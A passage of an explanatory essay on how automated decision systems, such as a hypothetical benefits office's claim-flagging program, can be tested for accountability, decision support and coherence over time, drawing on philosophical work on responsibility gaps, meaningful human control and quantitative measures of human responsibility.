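# Accountability, decision support and coherence over time: how automated decision systems are tested

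## Automated decision systems and the three tests applied to them

An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or shapes decisions, together with the people and procedures around it. Welfare agencies use such systems to sort claims, lenders to set credit limits, employers to filter job applications, and immigration officers to assess who may enter a country. Some follow a few written rules, while others use machine learning, in which software derives rules from past examples.

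An outsider can ask three questions about any automated decision system. Must someone still answer for its decisions? Do people decide better with its help than alone? Does it stay coherent as data, software, staff and purposes change? The questions come from separate literatures, and nobody seems to have published a standard that combines them.

### Software, people and procedures

Definitions of automated decision systems differ mainly in how much human involvement they allow. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) includes any decision that one person or organisation makes about another using an automated process, whether the process produces the decision or only information that a human relies on. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is about as broad, covering technology that "assists or replaces the judgment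 of human decision-makers". The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is narrower on this point. Cobbe and colleagues note that its higher standards apply only to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes even simple rule-based programs if the rules replace somebody's judgement. It excludes a program that applies a clear regulation to turn away everyone under 18, because officials never had any discretion over that decision. It includes a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers, but not one that directs the public to the right web page. The distinction is not always this clear. A program that checks whether two claimants "live together" seems mechanical, but someone had to decide what living together means before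 the program could check for it.

People and procedures count as part of the system because no test of the software alone, however good, will catch faults that start outside it. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, argued in 2019 that treating these systems as technology narrows the debate to accuracy and data quality. This leaves out the decision to use a system for a given purpose, who developed it, and how an agency bought and deployed it. Cobbe and colleagues add that problems often start outside the model, in its purpose or in the assumptions of the people who designed and use it.

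### A benefits office

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week, and a system flags 200 of them for refusal. A caseworker makes the decision, and an appeals panel can reverse it.

The numbers are made up, but the arrangement is ordinary. The Government of Canada lists software that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer among the uses its directive covers. The automated decision system here includes the program that produces the flags, the caseworker, the instructions the office gives about flagged claims, and the time it allows for reading those claims.

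### Support and delegation

To describe how people and machines share work, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so the question of whether a system is automated rarely has a yes-or-no answer.

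In the benefits office, the software might pull a claimant's income records (acquiring) and compare them with the conditions for the benefit (analysing). It also recommends a decision when it flags a claim for refusal, but the caseworker makes that decision. Another program may then stop the payment and send the letter. A second office could buy the same software and show its caseworkers only the mismatch in the income records, with no recommendation. A third could let the software refuse claims and post the letters by itself.

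The first two offices use decision support, in which a system informs or advises while a person makes the choice. The third has moved to delegation, in which a system acts within limits set by a person, without anyone approving each step. Even if a caseworker reads a sample of the third office's refusals a week later, the office has still delegated them, because each refusal took effect before anyone looked at it.

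When Canadian officials reviewed their directive, its scope clause referred to systems that "recommend or make" a decision. A Government of Canada consultation paper reported that the distinction between recommending and making a decision was unclear and had caused confusion about which systems the rules covered. The officials had meant to include any system that influences the decision, but the word "recommend" did not make this clear. The later guide avoids the problem by counting many uses as partial automation, including a score or summary shown to an officer, an intermediate decision in a series, and even a final decision by the system that an officer then reviews.

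As of April 2024, the directive allows a system to decide without direct human involvement when the likely impact is small or moderate, but requires a human to make the final decision when it is high or very high. Assigning the decision to a person has some value, but it cannot guarantee that the person exercises any judgment. A caseworker who has two minutes per file and confirms every flag still meets the requirement.

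A more general worry about the four functions is that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber on this point when they replied to a critique by him. The models' predictions tend to differ from real-life observations. It therefore seems safest to use the four functions to describe which tasks an office has given to the software. How well the caseworker will do the remaining tasks is a separate, empirical question.

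### Answering to a forum

People often use "accountability" as general praise. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word had come to resemble a dustbin of good intentions, and proposed a narrower definition. Under his definition, an actor is accountable to a forum if it has to explain and justify what it did, if the forum can question and judge it, and if it may face consequences as a result. The actor is a person or an organisation. The forum may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. It need not be the body that gave the actor its powers, as when a court holds to account an official it did not appoint.

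On this view, account-giving has three stages: the actor informs the forum about what it did and why, the forum questions the information or the conduct, and the forum passes judgment. Bovens sides with scholars who also include the possibility of consequences in the concept, since without it an actor merely volunteers information. Other scholars would stop at judgment. He deliberately defines consequences loosely, so that they include fines, a ruined reputation and a veto on the decision. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who can only publish criticism may still prompt action by a parliament with greater powers.

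This definition excludes some things that often pass for accountability. Publishing the flagging program's source code would be transparency, which may help a forum but does not supply one. Consulting claimants before the office buys the program would be participation, which comes before the conduct, while accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. Bovens's later *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. The test discussed here concerns the mechanism.

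The appeals panel meets one condition for being a forum, since it can reverse a decision and Bovens counts the power to block or amend decisions as a consequence. But if the panel simply re-reads the file and substitutes its own answer, it holds nobody to account, because nobody has asked about the refusal or had to explain it. The appeal still corrects the decision and gets the claimant the money, which matters a good deal.

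The office will also answer to more than one forum. Cobbe and colleagues apply Bovens's scheme to automated decisions and list his five kinds of accountability: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. Each kind of forum needs different information. The panel needs one claimant's file, an auditor needs the pattern across all the refusals, and a court may want to know who authorised the program and under what power. An explanation of how the model reached one score might not satisfy any of them.

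### Kinds of responsibility

Being accountable to a forum is different from being to blame, but "responsible" can mean either, among other things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this with a story about a sea captain, which Johnson uses in *Responsibility* to distinguish the word's senses. As captain, the man was responsible for his passengers and crew. This is role responsibility, the duties that come with a position. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. This is causal responsibility, which storms can also have. Doctors thought him sane and therefore responsible for his actions, a sense that concerns his capacity. The courts then held him legally responsible, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths.

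Moral responsibility requires more than a causal link. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an essay by the philosopher Antony Duff, starts from the common analysis that it also requires control and knowledge. If I break your vase because a child runs into me, I lack control. If I break it by opening a door, unaware that you have just put it behind there, I lack knowledge. In both cases I helped to cause the breakage but am not to blame for it.

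Legal responsibility can be narrower or broader than moral blame. Under the English law of criminal damage, someone who breaks a vase through mere carelessness commits no offence, though we might well blame them. Other offences are strict, so someone can be guilty of letting polluting matter into controlled water even if they had no reasonable way of knowing about it. Duff thinks such convictions are unjust.

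When the benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, the caseworker has role responsibility for that claim. Her causal responsibility may be slight if she refuses nearly everything the system flags. Her moral responsibility depends on whether she had the time and authority to decide otherwise, and whether she could have known that the flag was wrong. The office may be legally liable regardless. In some cases nobody meets the conditions for moral responsibility, and philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

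Duff also distinguishes answerability from liability. If I drive into your parked car, you can demand an explanation before you know whether I was at fault. I owe you one even if my steering failed without warning, and my answer may clear me. Similarly, the caseworker or the office can owe the panel an explanation for a refusal that turns out to be nobody's fault. A system can therefore pass a test of accountability without anyone being blamed.

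### The three tests

The accountability test is whether some person or organisation must explain the system's decisions to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. The test comes from ethics and law and draws heavily on the study of public administration.

The decision-support test measures whether a person makes better decisions with the system than without it. This question belongs to human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, and to research on decision-making. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described the misuse of automation as overreliance that leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. The tendency to follow a system's output without adequate checking is now called automation bias. The software's accuracy alone does not show whether people decide better with it. As Parasuraman and colleagues put it, automation changes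 human activity and does not merely replace it, so a caseworker who receives flags is doing a different job from the one she did before.

The coherence test checks over time whether the system still treats like cases alike and serves the same purpose, whether someone authorises and records each change, and whether users' understanding of the system stays valid. It comes from software maintenance and the administrative ideal of consistency.

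Even an ordinary system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who asked how an automated system had calculated a rental subsidy. The applicant could not have the information because the system belonged to a third party and was protected intellectual property. The software may have applied one formula to every tenant for years, which would make it coherent over time, but a tenant who wanted an account of the result would still not have got one.

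The benefits office could pass the accountability test and still fail the decision-support test. It passes the first if the caseworker signs each refusal and gives reasons, and the panel questions her about them and reverses bad refusals, because someone then answers for every decision. It fails the second if she judges claims less accurately than she did before the flags arrived, because she used to read the whole file and now reads only the part that the system highlights.

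Finally, suppose a careful trial shows that caseworkers decide better with the flags, and the office then lends the system to a housing department. The trial provides very little evidence about how well the system will work there, since the claimants and the rules are different. Canada's guide treats this kind of transfer as a new system that needs a fresh assessment, and it treats any change in the population the system affects the same way. Routine maintenance needs no such assessment, nor does retraining that "does not significantly impact" how the system works. This exemption is sensible for any single update, but twenty updates, each too small to require an assessment, could together change the system significantly. Gradual change that nobody decided on (drift) often happens this way.

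The Canadian directive is perhaps the closest to a rule that addresses all three tests. For accountability, it names a responsible official, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, and requires that clients be told how to challenge a decision. For coherence, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule and to update their impact assessment when a system's functions or scope change. The directive covers decision support less fully. Departments must train their staff and allow human intervention where appropriate, but the listed requirements do not include comparing officers' decisions with the system to those they would have made without it.

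## When someone can be held responsible for an automated decision

Canada's directive names an official who answers for each automated decision system it covers, so an auditor or a court knows whom to question. But the official may have been unable to foresee or stop a bad decision, in which case it is unclear what they could usefully say about it. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether machine learning makes this situation unavoidable, and about what a person needs, besides the official role, to be responsible for what a system does.

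### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. Operators can learn from the manual what a machine will do, which gives them control over it. If an operator follows the manual and damage results, the operator is responsible, but if the machine does something outside the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded.

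Sometimes neither party is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible for the loss and that society simply bears the cost. His worry is that learning machines will make such cases common. The argument runs roughly as follows:

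1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. Some machines change their own rules while in use, in response to their surroundings.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can sufficiently predict or control what such a machine will do on a given occasion.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the things such machines do.

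Matthias focuses mainly on the third premise. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct each one. An expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, is harder to follow, but its makers can still read the rules. A neural network has no such rules to read, so its makers can learn what it does only by testing it. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error, so it must make mistakes to learn. Even the test results go out of date, because the machine keeps learning after testing ends.

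Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but no one could have predicted this particular wait from that proof. Matthias denies that such statistical assurances settle the question of responsibility. A human supervisor cannot always be held responsible either, since some machines act too fast to supervise and others have more information than the operator. He adds that society will not give up such machines.

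The third premise is most plausible for systems that keep learning while in use, and many do not. If the benefits office's flagging program learned from past claims and then stayed fixed until the next update, the office could test it on old claims and estimate how often it would be wrong, but could not predict which claimants its errors would harm.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that responsibility does not require foresight of the particular harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, discuss someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person could not predict the result, but cannot blame the coin for it either. Similarly, if tests show that one flag in twenty is wrong, the office can expect about ten bad flags among its 200 each week, and it chose to use the system anyway. Matthias anticipates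 a version of this reply. He concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without adequate warnings, but distinguishes this from responsibility for the executive's wait. The two are different, though it is not obvious how much a forum loses if it can only question the choice to use the system.

Another reply is that people have duties before anything goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, yet we hold him responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to pilots, who must check before take-off, or have others check, that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Designers must make that check possible. Some philosophers go further, holding that anyone who sets a machine to act on their behalf takes on responsibility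 for it beforehand. If so, a responsibility gap appears only when we forget that the machine had no right to act on its own.

This reply works well when the person with the duty can carry it out. But an office could announce that its caseworkers are responsible for every flag without giving them any way to check one. The law can even impose liability without fault, as some propose for AI agents, which would compensate the claimant without showing that anybody deserved blame.

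Simpson and Müller, writing about military robots in 2016, doubt that responsibility is the crucial moral question and ask instead whether the robots distribute risk fairly. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call this view deflationist and Matthias's view fatalist, and reject both. They think deflationists underestimate how much AI changes the attribution of blame. But they also deny that learning machines created the problem, since bureaucracies and corporations have long caused harms for which no individual was clearly to blame.

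Matthias's argument seems to support a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. Even if nobody is to blame for a particular wrong flag, somebody may be responsible for buying the program, skipping tests or allowing only two minutes per file. Whether anyone is responsible depends on how the office has arranged its work.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven asked what sort of arrangement would keep someone responsible. They were writing about autonomous weapons, at a time when governments and campaigners were calling for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Their answer adapts a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, under which a person is morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a stranger outside needs help and still be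 unable to leave the house. We excuse her because her process does not respond to the reason she recognises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machines through which people act as part of the process, which leads them to two conditions.

The first condition is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A more precise version of this condition draws on Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which knowing something depends partly on what a person would have believed if the facts had been different. For example, one image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong property even when its answers were right.

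The flagging program could fail in the same way. Suppose paper claims used to contain more errors than online ones, and the program learned to flag paper claims. It may score well on old data, but it would not flag the same claimant, with the same income, if they applied online, even though nothing relevant to the benefit had changed. Tracking also requires behaviour to change when the reasons do. If parliament exempts carers from an income limit and the program keeps flagging them, it no longer tracks the reasons of the people whose rules it applies.

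A system that deals in probabilities can meet the tracking condition if it responds reliably enough for its purpose, but someone has to decide how reliable is enough. The condition also leaves open whose reasons count. They may be a designer's or a legislator's as well as the operator's, and they may be bad reasons. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks her reasons and she is plainly culpable. This kind of control is necessary for a system to be morally acceptable, but not sufficient.

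The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold those effects against them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which different people have each kind of understanding. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Although everyone has acted in good faith, the condition is not met because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

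A benefits office can easily end up in the same position. The supplier knows that the program handles irregular earnings badly but assumes caseworkers will catch the mistakes. The caseworker, who knows her name goes on the refusal, assumes the supplier has tested the program on people like this claimant. Training her in the program's weaknesses might close this gap, but naming her as the responsible person would not.

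### Near and distant reasons

Many reasons can lie behind a single action, which makes tracking harder to satisfy. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges these reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what a system does. For example, a driver steers right to leave the motorway, and leaves the motorway to get home. The intention to steer is a proximal reason, close to the movement of the car and too simple to break down further. The plan to get home safely is a distal reason. Traffic laws and social norms, which express the reasons of governments and societies, are more distant still.

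Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. Tesla argued in its defence that the driver had not been monitoring the car, despite several warnings to take the wheel. In terms of proximal reasons, the car was under his control, since it would have slowed if he had braked. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car did not respond to that intention, because it detected neither the lorry nor that the driver was in no position to step in. They suggest that the car could have slowed and stopped in the emergency lane once he ignored the warnings.

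An override button in the benefits office gives the caseworker proximal control, because pressing it stops a refusal from going out. A reviewer who checks only that the button works will not learn whether the whole arrangement serves the distal reason, which is presumably to pay everyone who qualifies. That depends on how often the caseworker has grounds to press the button and what happens when she does not.

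One difficulty for the theory is that people who disagree about which reasons are relevant will disagree about whether a system tracks them, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also objects that tracking conflicts with theories on which reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they do not belong to anyone in particular. It is also unclear whether an organisation can ever fully achieve meaningful human control. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, treats it as a principle to guide design and denies that it is an end-state.

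### Four properties to design for

Neither condition specifies what an engineer should build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, derived four properties from them that are more practical to apply. The group, which included engineers, designers and philosophers, arrived at the properties by brainstorming, so these are best read as informed proposals that still need testing. One of their two running examples is a hiring system that scores candidates' video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody learns how the software computed the scores.

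- **An explicit moral domain.** Designers state where the system can operate and where it ought to, and build it to stay within those limits. A hammer can injure a person, but that is not an acceptable use of it. For hiring, the statement would have to cover the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the candidates' interest in how they present themselves.
- **Compatible representations.** The people and the software need compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. "Creativity" may mean one thing to the employer, another to the candidate, and something else again in the software's training data.
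- **Ability and authority to match responsibility.** A person should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. A manager with the final say over hiring who merely signs off the software's list has authority without the ability to use it.
- **Links between the system's actions and human decisions.** Looking forward, anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. Looking backward from any outcome, an investigator should be able to find the decisions that led to it.

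Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that the last property may require more than tracing originally did. The original account required only that a suitable person exist somewhere in the chain. The last property also requires a record of the decisions, because without one nobody could find that person. The third property matters most for a test that requires only a name. Under this property, a reviewer compares what the named person must answer for with what they could have changed, and treats a large mismatch as a design fault.

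### Four conditions for the person who oversees

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a more direct way to examine the caseworker. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and say a person needs four things to do that. The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, enough knowledge of her situation and of what she could do about it. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. The fourth is fitting intentions, which here means that she wants to reduce the risk.

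A caseworker in the benefits office who meets all four conditions can stop a refusal, has time to read the file, is alert enough to read it properly, and wants claimants to get what they are legally entitled to.

Suppose the override button is on her screen, but each night a second program restores every flag she has overridden. She has lost causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such buttons "pseudo-options", because they only seem to influence the system. Even if she knows that a refusal is wrong and cares about it, the claimant will still get the refusal letter.

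A claims reviewer may have the power to reverse any automated decision but lack the epistemic access to tell which ones she should reverse. At two minutes per file, she gets through a week's 200 flagged claims in under seven hours. If a proper reading takes fifteen minutes, the same files need fifty hours, more than a working week.

Self-control can fail even when a person has the necessary power, time and information. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A caseworker near the end of her two-hundredth file may be in a similar state. It would be odd to treat this as a defect of character, since almost anyone in the job would lose focus too.

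Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as the combination of causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. Suppose the caseworker meets the first three conditions but dislikes a certain group of claimants and confirms wrong flags against them. She is fully responsible, but her oversight is ineffective and may be worse than none. An appeals panel could rightly blame her, so the accountability test would have identified someone responsible even though the safeguard she was supposed to provide had failed.

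The conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. European data protection law raises a similar question about whether a human took a real part in a decision, and researchers have proposed numerical measures of a person's share in an outcome. Even without a threshold, the four conditions are useful because each suggests a different repair. For example, if a person's controls have no effect, the controls need to be fixed, and more training will not help.

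People who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but accountability can also weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues' analysis suggests that if the office requires a written report for every override but nothing for a confirmation, a caseworker might let through a flag she knows is wrong because she cannot think how to justify overriding it. The panel would do well to ask for reasons for both overrides and confirmations.

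### Four kinds of gap

So far the argument has been mostly about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this is too narrow, and that Matthias described only one of at least four responsibility gaps.

A culpability gap arises when a wrong occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. In a crash involving an automated car, the parties might include the driver, the manufacturer, two software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, a standards body and the agency that licensed the driver. Perhaps none of them could have predicted or prevented the crash. If this happens often, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect people to have less incentive to take care and victims to be less likely to get compensation. People may also look for a scapegoat.

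A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain to one another why they acted as they did, even if nobody did anything wrong. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may make the correct diagnosis and still be unable to tell her patient why she made it. A public accountability gap arises when public agents cannot give the explanation they owe to a public forum. When a government relies on automated systems, some of its discretion moves to IT experts and data analysts, who often work in private companies and whose work is harder for the public to examine.

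The last is a gap in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. It appears when the people who design or use a system do not know they have this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of engineers and managers who look only at the technical benefits of AI.

A named official can help most with the public gap, if she can get answers from the supplier. She does little for the claimant who asks the caseworker "why me?" and learns only that the score was high. Her appointment also doesn't mean that anyone has checked how the program treats people with irregular earnings. If no one has, that failure of active responsibility could last for years before someone brings a wrong refusal to a forum, so a reviewer has to ask separately who is checking now.

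Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are wary of fixes that address one responsibility gap and leave the rest. Explainable software may help a doctor talk to her patient, but it will not make a hospital manager care about the explanation. Stricter liability may compensate victims without changing how engineers understand their own duties. In 2021 they proposed designing for meaningful human control as a more comprehensive approach, but only as a sketch for future research to develop.

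### Four barriers

Gaps of this kind are partly a matter of how organisations behave when somebody complains. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that computers put in the way of accountability. She returned to them as a co-author of Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. Each barrier hides something that a forum needs to know:

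| Barrier | What it hides | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Who caused the harm | The supplier, the IT department and the caseworker each did a part |
| "Bugs" | Whether anyone was at fault | "All software has errors" |
| The computer as scapegoat | Who should answer | "The system refused you" |
| Ownership without liability | The tie between owning the software and answering for it | The supplier's contract disclaims responsibility |

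Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning strengthens all four barriers. It may worsen the problem of many hands by adding the people who collected and labelled the old claims to the list. It also changes the second barrier. Somebody can find and fix the mistake behind a wrong flag from a rule-based program, but a wrong flag from a statistical model may be one of its expected errors. Unless someone has stated beforehand how many errors are acceptable, and for whom, the office can describe any failure as normal. Cooper and colleagues see some promise in research on robustness, the study of whether a model behaves as expected under unusual or hostile conditions, because researchers must define what they expect.

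Cooper and colleagues also revise Nissenbaum's account, which ties accountability to blame, by joining it to Bovens's account, in which an actor answers to a forum. The forum must then settle who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. They allow that the accountable person may not have caused the harm. An organisation may designate someone because of her position, her ability to explain what happened, or her capacity to pay. This partly defends holding a named official accountable, provided the forum, like Duff, distinguishes answering for a harm from being to blame for it.

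### Crumple zones and sinks

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, though the operator may have had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Many accounts blamed pilot error. The pilots did make errors, but Elish points out that years of automated flying had given them little practice at taking over when the autopilot disconnected.

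The caseworker with two minutes per file could easily become a crumple zone. Her signature is on the refusal, she is easy to find, and she had formal authority to decide otherwise. If the panel disciplines her and goes no further, the accountability test appears to have been met, because a person explained herself to a forum and faced consequences. Elish's point gives the panel a reason to ask who set the time limit and who chose the program before it decides how far her signature makes her responsible.

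In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies described nearly the opposite failure, the accountability sink, in which a decision comes from a policy or procedure and complaints from the people it affects cannot reach anyone able to change it. An airline passenger who loses her seat can complain to the gate attendant, but the attendant did not make the rule and cannot bend it, and whoever did make it never hears from her. Davies holds that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it, so an organisation that takes discretion away from its front-line staff also removes their accountability, whether or not anybody intended this.

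Accountability sinks are older than computers, and they can be useful because few people would want a caseworker to waive the rules for whoever complained the loudest. They do harm when a rule is wrong and nobody who could correct it finds out. A caseworker can also be held responsible for a decision she had no power to change. She may tell a claimant on the telephone that she is sorry but cannot alter the score, then face a panel six months later as the person who signed. A reviewer could look for a sink by following one justified complaint through the office to see whether it reaches somebody with the power to change the program or the instructions, and whether that person has to reply.

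## Measuring how much of a decision is the human's

An appeals panel that questions a caseworker about a wrong refusal still has to work out how much she contributed to it. Her signature shows that she had role responsibility for the claim, but not how much causal responsibility she had for the refusal. Computer scientists have proposed a way to measure causal responsibility for a single outcome, and engineers have proposed a way to measure it over a long run of decisions. The two measures can give very different results for the same caseworker.

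### Pivotal choices

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start with an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result by voting the other way. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, nobody could have reversed it alone, but it would be odd to conclude that none of the votes helped to cause the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore ask how much else would have to change before one person's choice decided the outcome. If N is the smallest number of changes that would do it, the person's degree of responsibility is

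1/(N + 1).

In the 11 to 0 vote, five other voters have to switch sides before one more vote is decisive, so N is 5 and each voter gets 1/6. In the 6 to 5 vote, N is 0 and each of the six voters in the majority gets 1. Six people can each get 1 for the same result, so the values are not shares of a fixed total. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

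The same rule applies when one cause is a backup for another. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's responsibility is 1/2, because one change (Billy not throwing) would make her throw decisive, and Billy's is 0.

In the benefits office, the caseworker usually scores 1 for a refusal she confirms, since the office would have paid the claim if she had decided otherwise. But if the office runs the nightly program described earlier, which restores every flag she overrides, the refusal would have gone out whatever she decided. Her choice would matter only if someone switched off the program, so she scores 1/2, which seems high for a person who could not have stopped the refusal.

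The value also depends on how an analyst models the situation. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers a voter who controls 1,000 votes and another who controls one, both supporting the winner. If the model lets the large voter split the votes evenly, that one change would make the small voter decisive, so the small voter gets 1/2. If the model lets the 1,000 votes move only as a block, the small voter could never have mattered and gets 0. A panel and an office could likewise reach different values even if they agreed about what happened.

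Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame. This is the degree of responsibility a person could expect to have, given what they knew when they acted. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a caseworker who confirms a flag, knowing only that one flag in twenty is wrong, has a degree of blame of 1/20 for a wrongful refusal. Chockler and Halpern add that in law, what someone ought to have known may matter more than what they did know. They deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, so neither number measures moral responsibility.

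In everyday work with software, the 1/(N + 1) measure does not distinguish a caseworker who reads each file from one who confirms each flag unread. Both get 1 for every refusal, because either could have decided otherwise. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that the measure applies to one known set of past actions. The designer of a system needs to know a person's average influence over many future cases.

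### What the flag leaves uncertain

Douer and Meyer's own measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about a result before you learn it. Entropy is zero if you already know the result and one bit for a fair coin. For a coin that lands heads 95% of the time it is only about 0.29 bits, because you would rarely be surprised. If p(x) is the probability of each possible result x, the entropy is

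H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

For a decision with two options, let X be the human's action and Y the system's output. Douer and Meyer define the human's responsibility as

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X).

The score is the average uncertainty that remains about what the person will do once you know the system's output, divided by the uncertainty before you know it. A caseworker scores 0 if you can predict her every action from the system's flags, and 1 if the flags don't help you predict her at all.

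Suppose two caseworkers, Ruth and Daniel, each handle 1,000 claims, of which the system flags 200. Ruth refuses 95% of the flagged claims and 1% of the others, while Daniel refuses 60% and 10%. They refuse almost the same number in total, 198 and 200, so without the flags their decisions are about equally hard to predict, with an entropy of 0.72 bits per claim. With the flags, Ruth's decisions are easy to predict. Her entropy is 0.29 bits for a flagged claim and 0.08 bits for an unflagged one, which averages to 0.12 bits because four claims in five are unflagged. Her score is 0.12 divided by 0.72, or about 0.17. Daniel's entropies are 0.97 and 0.47 bits, which average to 0.57, so his score is about 0.79.

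The numerator also equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the action and the output together. Douer and Meyer's (2019) manuscript on their experiments, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, misprints this as H(X,Y) − H(X). The error hardly changes the results for Ruth and Daniel, because they refuse claims about as often as the system flags them, but it can matter a good deal in other cases.

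For example, a colleague who decides every claim by tossing a coin scores 1, because the system's flags don't help predict a coin toss. (The misprinted formula would give her 0.72.) She would also refuse about 500 claims out of 1,000, many of them valid. The score measures how independent a person's actions are of the system's output, so a high score doesn't show that the person is good at the job.

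A low score is also hard to interpret. Suppose Ruth never looks at the flags and reads every file carefully, and the system is also very accurate. They will mostly agree because both are mostly right, so her score will be low, as it would be if she copied the flags. Douer and Meyer describe the score as the human's unique contribution, and in that sense a low value may be fair, since the software would usually have reached the same answer without her. But a panel that wants to know whether she did her job needs other evidence, such as how she handles flags the office already knows are wrong.

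Douer and Meyer also use the model to predict how much a person should contribute if she knows how good the system is and makes the best use of its output. The prediction depends mainly on how well the person and the system each tell the two kinds of case apart. If the system's sensitivity, the model's measure of this ability, is more than double the person's, her predicted score is below 20%. An office that buys a program much better at this than its caseworkers, and keeps them to satisfy a rule about human involvement, should therefore expect them to contribute little.

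### Two laboratory experiments

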